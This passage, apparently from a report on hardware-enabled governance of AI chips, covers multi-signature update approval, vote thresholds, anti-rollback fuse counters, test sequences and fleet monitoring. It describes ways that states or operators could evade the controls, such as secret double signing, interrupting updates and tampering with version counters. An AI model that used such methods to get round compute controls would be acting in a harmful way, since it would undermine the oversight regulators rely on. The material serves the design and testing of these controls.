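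The same can happen when an update is too loose. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that secretly learns to bypass the rules on many chips and then refuses to sign any change. The other approvers know about the hole and have a fix, but no chip will accept it without that state's signature. In another scenario, an approver that has already freed its own chips refuses to sign anything, so that everyone else's chips lock down when the current release expires.

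The approvers could reduce this risk by signing a return package, of the kind described earlier, when they sign the update. Nobody knows at that point whose chips a fault would affect, so nobody has a particular reason to refuse.

### What an extension can and cannot repair

Extending a licence's lifetime keeps chips running while the approvers argue, but it does not undo a faulty update that the chips have already installed. For example, if chips raise their minimum accepted version when they install a release, three of the five approvers could sign an extension, but the chips would still be unable to return to the earlier version.

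| Decision | Chip still on release 7 | Chip that installed release 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Three approvers extend release 7 | Keeps working under the old rules | No help, because the chip refuses release 7 |
| Three approvers extend release 8 | No effect | Keeps running, with the bug |
| All five approvers sign release 9 | Can install the correction | Can install the correction |
| No agreement on anything | Locks down when release 7 expires | Locks down when release 8 expires |

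A faulty update harms only the operators who installed it promptly. After one such episode, sensible operators would install every update on the last possible day.

An extension could help both groups if it also permitted a return to release 7. But three approvers could then reverse a decision that all five had made, so a tighter rule would last only as long as a majority supported it. A time limit would be a reasonable compromise. For example, three approvers could permit one return of up to 30 days during the first 30 days of a new release. An evader would gain at most 60 days under the old rules, and the approvers would have that long to agree on a correction.

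Extensions also make secret *double signing* possible. For example, all five approvers might publicly sign release 8, which tightens the rules, while one of them privately signs an extension for release 7 and keeps using that release in its own data centres. A chip running release 7 cannot detect that release 8 exists. If an extension needs only one signature, one dishonest approver can do this alone.

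Aarne and Petrie offer three remedies, each with a drawback:

- Requiring more signatures for an extension makes secrecy harder, but it also makes it easier for a few approvers to block an honest one.
- Attestation, combined with a refusal to go back, would expose chips that had stayed on release 7. It does not reach chips that the owner has reported lost. This remedy also creates the table's second column, because a chip that cannot return to release 7 gains nothing when the approvers extend it.
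- Each approver could keep its signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers or dates every signature and refuses to sign two releases for the same period. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

The last remedy could hinder a repair. If an approver has signed release 8 for April to June and then finds the bug, its device would not extend release 7 for the same months. The device would need an exception, perhaps one that lets it sign a conflicting extension only after the approver has published the request. This would prevent secret extensions while still allowing open ones.

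### Counting the votes

The alternative to unanimity is a vote in which any *k* of *n* approvers can pass an update. Let *r* be the number who refuse. The other *n* − *r* can still sign, so the update fails only if *n* − *r* is less than *k*. The smallest number of refusals that blocks it is therefore

r = n − k + 1.

If an update needs signatures from three of five approvers, it takes three refusals to block it, because two refusals still leave three willing signers. For *n* approvers and *k* required signatures, *International Security Applications* gives the number of votes needed to block a rule as *n* − *k*, which is one too few.

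The table compares three thresholds for five approvers. In the last column, each approver is assumed to have a 95 percent chance of signing a repair within a week, independently of the others.

| Signatures required | Refusals that block a repair | Stolen keys that can pass a false update | Chance of enough signatures within a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 99.9% |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 97.7% |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 77.4% |

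Refusals would not really be independent, because allied governments tend to refuse together. Requiring four of five signatures looks like a good choice if delay is the main worry, since one missing signature would not block approval. It is a poor choice for a state that fears the other four, because they could give approval without it.

Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason, and a state could get one by holding several votes. If an update needs seven of ten votes, any four can block it. If two major states hold four votes each and the smaller states share the other two, either major state can block an update alone, and the two together can pass one. A repair then needs both major states to agree, however many voters there officially are.

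*Technical Options* includes a short program for checking the signatures. It takes the fingerprint of the update and goes through the attached signatures, skipping any from unknown signers and any repeats from the same signer. It accepts the update once it has counted *k* valid signatures. Without the check for repeats, one approver could get an update accepted by signing it *k* times. The program checks only signatures, so a chip also needs the version check or the expiry date.

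Petrie and Aarne also suggest different approval thresholds for different changes, which would make many repairs easier. Changing the whole system might take a large majority, while changing one number within a fixed range might take a smaller one. In the example, new code could require all five approvers, while three could set the largest allowed job anywhere between 1,000 and 10,000 chips. If a limit of 1,000 proved too low for legitimate work, three approvers could raise it. Fixing the counting bug would still take all five because the bug is in the code, but three could let some of the halted jobs run by raising the limit.

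An update may also change who the approvers are, and a mistake in that change could be the hardest to undo. If the new list contains damaged keys, nobody can sign a correction. The chip should accept a new list only if enough of both the current and the new approvers have signed it, because the new approvers' signatures prove their keys work. The Update Framework has a similar rule for replacing its root keys.

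### Falling back to baseline rules

If the approvers cannot agree and the current release expires, the chip could fall back to one of the baseline rulesets mentioned earlier and keep doing some kinds of work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes two kinds that such a ruleset might allow. The first is any computation in a cluster too small to be dangerous. The chip would have to verify the cluster's size and its connections to the outside, so that nobody could join many small clusters into a large one. The second is any workload on a list that authorities have signed as safe, such as running a particular model with particular safeguards.

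During a dispute over release 8, a data centre that serves approved models could keep running under the baseline, while large training runs would stay halted. Aarne and Petrie think a baseline might make extensions unnecessary and majority voting easier to accept, because a state that disliked a new rule could follow the baseline instead. They doubt a major state would accept this for long if it meant giving up research on the most advanced AI.

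A baseline helps with a faulty update only if the operator can switch to it in time. If the chip switches only on expiry, an operator stuck with release 8 may have to wait up to three months. The designer should let operators switch to the baseline at any time. Its rules are stricter, so the regulator loses nothing. The baseline also needs its own code for measuring clusters, because if it shared the counter in release 8, it would have the same bug.

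Nobody can patch a baseline without its users' cooperation, so an operator who found a security flaw in it could deliberately let the regular rules expire. Approved workloads carry the same risk, because a model's dangers may become clear only years after an authority has signed it as safe. Aarne and Petrie consider a baseline too difficult for early versions of the technology and suggest that designers might add one later.

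Aarne and Petrie also describe an arrangement that needs no expiry and no anti-rollback protection. Updates are voluntary, and the first set of rules is very strict. Owners install an update only if it permits something new, so in practice the rules can only loosen. An update that is too strict does little harm, because owners decline it or return to the previous version. An update that is too loose is permanent, because no owner has a reason to give it up, and so is any security hole in the original firmware. They imagine governments choosing this arrangement after a major AI incident, when governments might ban all large workloads on new chips and then permit them one kind at a time.

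## Testing that a chip can go back only when permitted

A tester has to check on the same chip that it blocks old releases and that operators can undo a faulty update. A chip that rejected every release would pass the first test, and one that accepted every release would pass the second.

The sequence below does this in seven tests. It is invented, although several of the expected results come from CHIPS Alliance's specification for Caliptra. The test chip has an eight-step fuse counter, a stored minimum of 2 and a working release numbered 2. The order matters because the later tests depend on the power-cut test raising the minimum to 3.

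| Test | What the tester does | Expected result | Fuse steps used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a release below the minimum | Loads a genuine release numbered 1 | The chip refuses it and keeps release 2 | 0 |
| Accept a release equal to the minimum | Loads another release numbered 2 | It starts and finishes a calculation | 0 |
| Survive a power cut during a raise | Installs release 3 and cuts the power while the chip burns the fuses | The chip starts again, finishes the raise and has a minimum of 3 | 1 per cut |
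| Start the previous version after a failed update | Installs a release 4 that crashes on purpose | The chip returns to release 3 by itself, and the minimum stays at 3 | 0 |
| Accept a reissue | Loads release 2's rules in a new release numbered 3 | It starts and applies the old rules | 0 |
| Refuse a used or expired permission | Loads a valid permission to run release 2, returns to release 3, then tries the same permission again and an expired one | The chip runs release 2 the first time and refuses the other two attempts | 0 |
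| Report the stored minimum | Installs a working release 4 without raising the minimum, then requests a signed report | The report gives a running version of 4 and a minimum of 3 | 0 |

### How a chip can pass for the wrong reason

The release numbered 1 has to be a genuine old release. If the tester takes the current release and changes its number to 1, the signature no longer matches, so the chip rejects the file without comparing versions.

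The tester also has to try every route firmware can take to the chip. In Caliptra, sending the old release through the updater tests only the updater's version check. To test the version check in the start-up code, the tester has to write the old release directly into the chip's storage.

Caliptra also needs a test that it refuses old releases whose controller firmware has no list of component versions. Its start-up code skips the checks on individual components if it finds no list. An operator might therefore load a complete release from before the manufacturer added the list, with an old licence checker in it, as long as the main manifest's security version still passed. The manufacturer can prevent this by increasing the manifest's security version when it first adds the list.

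Even the simple case of a version equal to the minimum is worth testing, because a programmer can easily write "greater than" where the rule needs "greater than or equal to". The chip would then refuse its current release at the first restart after the minimum rises to that release's version.

After each power cut, the tester should read the individual fuses as well as the combined value, since a step stored in three fuses can read as complete when only one has burned. The tester should also simulate a fuse that does not burn at all. In the CHIPS Alliance design, the start-up code reads the fuses back after it raises the minimum for the component list. The published steps for raising an individual component's minimum do not include this check, so a failed burn there might go unnoticed.

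A crash is the easiest update failure to detect, so the tester should also install a release that hangs and one that starts normally but rejects every genuine licence. A hung chip can recover by itself only if it has a *watchdog timer*, which restarts the chip when the firmware does not respond in time. The 2017 draft of NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* lists these timers as a useful addition to signature checks, because a genuine release that hangs still passes a signature check.

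Once the reissue is running, the tester should try the original release 2 again. The chip should still refuse it.

The tester first checks that the chip accepts a valid permission, because a chip that refused every permission would pass all the refusal tests. The tester then changes one field at a time: the chip identity, the release, the random number or the expiry. If two fields were wrong, the chip might reject the permission for one error, which would hide a missing check on the other. Petrie's sample licences take about eight days each to expire, so the tester needs shorter ones of about 9 × 10^10 cycles, which last a minute at 1.5 billion cycles a second.

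The report test uses a chip whose running version differs from its minimum. If both were 3, the tester could not tell whether the firmware had read the minimum from the fuses or repeated the running version. Repeating the running version is a realistic mistake in a chip based on Caliptra, because Caliptra's specification includes the running version in attestation but does not describe a report of the stored minimum. A manufacturer that wants regulators to see the minimum would have to add that report.

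### Why testing uses up fuses

The power-cut test uses one step each time because the chip finishes the interrupted raise at its next start. Raising a new chip's minimum to 2 has already used two steps, so after one run through the seven tests, an eight-step counter has five steps left. If the manufacturer planned one raise a year, the chip has lost three years of updates.

One power cut proves very little, because the burn is short and the chip may be vulnerable for only part of it. The tester has to repeat the cut at many different moments. If 100 cuts cause no failure, the tester can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 percent. Showing that it is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 cuts without a failure.

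| Power cuts | Failure rate they rule out, with 95% confidence | New eight-step chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Above about 31% | 1 |
| 100 | Above about 3% | 13 |
| 3,000 | Above about 0.1% | 375 |

Few manufacturers would use up 375 accelerators on one test. They can do most of the cuts on a version of the chip that keeps its counter in rewritable memory, which tests the logic of the start-up code, and then test the burning on a small number of real chips.

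An independent auditor also needs to test some production chips, because the manufacturer may have configured them differently from the samples in its laboratory. These chips accept only releases signed with the real key, so the manufacturer has to sign the test releases, including the one that crashes. If that release leaked, a saboteur could use it to crash chips in any data centre. Each test release should therefore work only on the chips it lists, like the signed permissions described earlier.

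### Development chips and disable switches

Firmware engineers install dozens of releases a week and often need to return to an older one. Production chips would block the older release, and would also run out of fuse steps. Manufacturers therefore build development chips, which accept releases signed with a test key and may have rollback protection switched off.

In Caliptra, burning the disable fuse mentioned earlier does this and also stops the chip from using up its version fuses, so an engineer can move between releases indefinitely. But such a chip cannot be used for the refusal and power-cut tests, because they check behaviour that the fuse has disabled. An auditor should confirm whether anti-rollback protection is disabled before accepting any result.

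The switch is dangerous on a production chip because no later update could turn the protection back on. The protection is on by default and burning a fuse removes it, which makes removal slightly easier than it needs to be. If the factory instead had to burn a fuse to turn the protection on, a failed burn would leave a chip unprotected, but the factory could find that chip before selling it, and nobody could turn the protection off afterwards. CHIPS Alliance kept the existing arrangement for compatibility with earlier versions of Caliptra.

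CHIPS Alliance recommends that the start-up code also check the chip's life-cycle stage, so that a production chip would ignore the switch. The auditor can test this on a production chip by burning the disable fuse and then loading the release numbered 1, which the chip should still refuse. If the chip accepts it, the auditor has found a serious flaw and created an unrestricted accelerator, which should be destroyed.

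Reading the switch doesn't use up any fuses, so a manufacturer can check every chip before it leaves the factory and include the result in the chip's signed reports. The Android Open Source Project's *Compatibility Definition*, which sets the requirements for Android-compatible devices, already has a comparable rule for phones. They must correctly report whether their current state allows someone to replace the system software.

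A stolen development chip would be an AI accelerator with no policy enforcement, so the manufacturer should number these chips, track them and perhaps limit their speed.

### Counters that someone can change

MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains a catalogue of common weaknesses in software and hardware. Three Intel engineers submitted entry CWE-1328, *Security Version Number Mutable to Older Versions*, in 2020. It covers chips on which an attacker can change the stored version number.

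An attacker who lowers the number can install old, vulnerable firmware. Raising it makes the chip refuse genuine updates, which is a *denial of service* (an attack that stops a device from working as it should) and has the same effect as the fast-forward attack described earlier.

MITRE recommends storing the version number in hardware such as fuses and strictly controlling who can write to it. Write access must be restricted because a fuse stops an attacker from lowering the number but not from raising it. Caliptra restricts it by allowing only the start-up code to burn version fuses.

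MITRE rates two ways of finding the weakness as highly effective, reviewing the design before the chip is built and automated testing. The automated test should try to change the stored number and to install older firmware. For a governed chip, it should try to write both a lower and a higher number from the running firmware, the server's main processor and any debugging connection, and the number should stay the same every time. Attempts to raise the number should use a development chip with a simulated counter, since a successful attempt on real fuses would use up steps.

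The weakness has appeared in products on sale. GCVE's *Security Version Number Mutable to Older Versions*, which lists reported flaws filed under the same entry, includes one in Lexmark printers that became public in January 2025. Lexmark had recently added a feature to prevent downgrades, and somebody found a way to override it. The summary does not explain how, but the case shows that a manufacturer can ship rollback protection that can be bypassed.

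### What published standards require

NIST's guidelines come closest to covering both refusal and recovery, and they apply to servers and their components, including GPUs. In the 2017 draft, NIST requires that a device's normal update process be able to prevent an unauthorised return to an earlier version with a security weakness. It adds that going back can be a way to recover from a faulty update, but lets manufacturers decide whether to support this and asks those who do to control who can use it. The final version followed in 2018, and NIST's announcement still lists its three aims as protection, detection and recovery.

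The draft makes recovery mandatory for devices that claim to support it, but recovery means only replacing damaged or altered firmware with an authentic copy. A faulty update is authentic because the manufacturer signed it. A chip could therefore meet the requirement by detecting a corrupted copy of release 3.0 and replacing it with an intact copy that still contains the wrong key. NIST warns of a similar loop in which the recovery settings specify the same vulnerable version that an attacker has just exploited.

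Three other parts of the draft would cause problems on a governed chip:

- The recovery process only "should" protect against a return to a vulnerable version, whereas the normal update process "shall" be capable of preventing it. An operator would use the weaker route, so a regulator should make both mandatory.
- A person who is physically at the machine may install an earlier version, even on a device that otherwise does not allow it. NIST itself warns that this exposes devices to dishonest administrators. The operator of a governed chip is always physically at the machine.
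- NIST classes a device's policies as "critical data", separate from code, and lets the machine's administrator authorise changes to them. A device that supports recovery must also be able to restore this data to factory settings. On a governed chip, the factory policy may be the loosest one it ever had.

The designer can avoid the last problem by giving the policy file the same protection as firmware. NIST already extends this protection to settings written into the code, and requires that manufacturers be able to update the factory settings. PSA Certified warns more explicitly that an attacker could return a device's settings to their factory values, and recommends that rollback protection cover important settings too.

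PSA Certified's scheme strongly recommends rollback protection at Level 1 and requires it at Levels 2 and 3. Level 2 is a fixed-length laboratory test that covers basic software attacks (PSA Certified, 2025), and Level 3 adds substantial physical attacks (PSA Certified, 2022). Only Level 3 resembles the threat from an operator with physical access to the chip, and even its testing is time-limited, while an operator can continue for years. The scheme is also designed for small connected devices, so certifying an AI accelerator would need a different set of tests.

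Although PSA Certified favours an authorised way back, its description of the levels does not include a test that one works.

Android's rules are the clearest example of a standard that requires devices to refuse old software without requiring a way to undo a faulty update. Google introduced rollback protection with Android 8 and made it compulsory for phones that launched with Android 9, according to XDA Developers' *Android Oreo’s rollback protection required on phones launching with Android Pie*. The *Compatibility Definition* for Android 17 still requires it for the parts of storage that hold the Android system. The device integrity section, which contains this rule, does not require a fallback slot, a reissue or any other remedy for a faulty update, so a manufacturer can block old versions and leave owners stuck on a bad one without breaking any rule in that section.

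The same section only recommends rollback protection for firmware on a phone's other components, such as the modem and camera. XDA Developers quotes a developer's guess that Google made this optional because it would be expensive for small manufacturers. A regulator that copied the rule for AI chips would leave the usage meter unprotected if the manufacturer put it on a separate controller.

*Secure update module*, a set of requirements that evaluators can add to a security standard for a type of product, requires a function that goes back when errors occur during an update. OpenPRoT's *Firmware Resiliency*, part of an open specification for the security chips on server boards, adopts NIST's principles, but as of June 2026 the sections for its own requirements were still marked "TBD".

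A manufacturer could therefore satisfy these standards with a chip that has no way to undo a faulty policy update once the chip's minimum allowed version has risen. A regulator would have to add its own requirement for undoing such updates, preferably one that a tester can measure. For example, it could require that an operator whose chips have halted can return them to working rules within two days of approval, without replacing any hardware.

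### Warning signs in a live fleet

Laboratory tests cannot show how thousands of chips behave after several years of updates. The regulator or manufacturer can monitor the chips' behavior by collecting four numbers from each one: the version it is running, the version in its fallback slot, the stored minimum and the number of fuse steps left. In this example, every chip is supposed to have a stored minimum of 3.

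| Chip | Running | Fallback slot | Stored minimum | What it means | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0481 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Healthy | Nothing |
| 0482 | 3 | 2 | 3 | The chip has no usable fallback | Copy release 3 into the second slot |
| 0483 | 2 | 3 | 3 | The chip will refuse release 2 at its next start | Check that release 3 works, then switch to it |
| 0484 | 3 | 3 | 2 | The operator can still install release 2 | Find out why the raise did not happen |
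| 0485 | 3 | 3 | 5 | The chip will refuse both its copies at its next start | Keep it running until a release numbered 5 is ready |

Chips 0482 and 0483 are stuck between versions. They work for now, so nobody notices the problem until a restart or a damaged file stops them. Chip 0482 is in the same position as the updated Pixel phones described earlier.

The number of chips with a minimum below the plan helps to narrow down the cause. At the illustrative rate used earlier, one failure per billion steps, a fleet of 100,000 chips should have almost no fuses that failed to burn. If fifty chips have the wrong minimum, the regulator should therefore look for another explanation, such as interrupted updates, a disable switch left on or tampering. If all fifty belong to one operator, the regulator should start with that operator.

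A minimum version higher than planned is more urgent, because the chip may fail to boot the next time it restarts. If every chip that installed a particular release has this problem, somebody probably numbered the release wrongly. If a few chips with different releases have it, somebody may have found a way to write to the counter.

Fuse steps can also run out faster than the manufacturer planned. Suppose it planned for eight raises in eight years, and the fleet has used three by the end of the first year. At that rate, the remaining five will last another 20 months. The usual cause would be a regulator that repeatedly loosens and retightens a rule. The manufacturer should warn the regulator while there are still steps left, so that the regulator can enforce rule changes through licences instead.

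Some problems show up only over time. An update that fails repeatedly on the same operator's chips may be faulty, or the operator may be interrupting it to keep the old rules. Repeated requests for permission to run an old release may mean that a fault remains unfixed or that the operator prefers that release. NIST's draft suggests recording whether each update or recovery was authorised, who authorised it and when. With this log, the regulator can compare the number of raises it approved with the number of steps burned on each chip.

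Existing monitoring would miss much of this. A pass-or-fail check of the running firmware, like the one in NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service, would pass chips 0481, 0482, 0484 and 0485, because all four run the same release.
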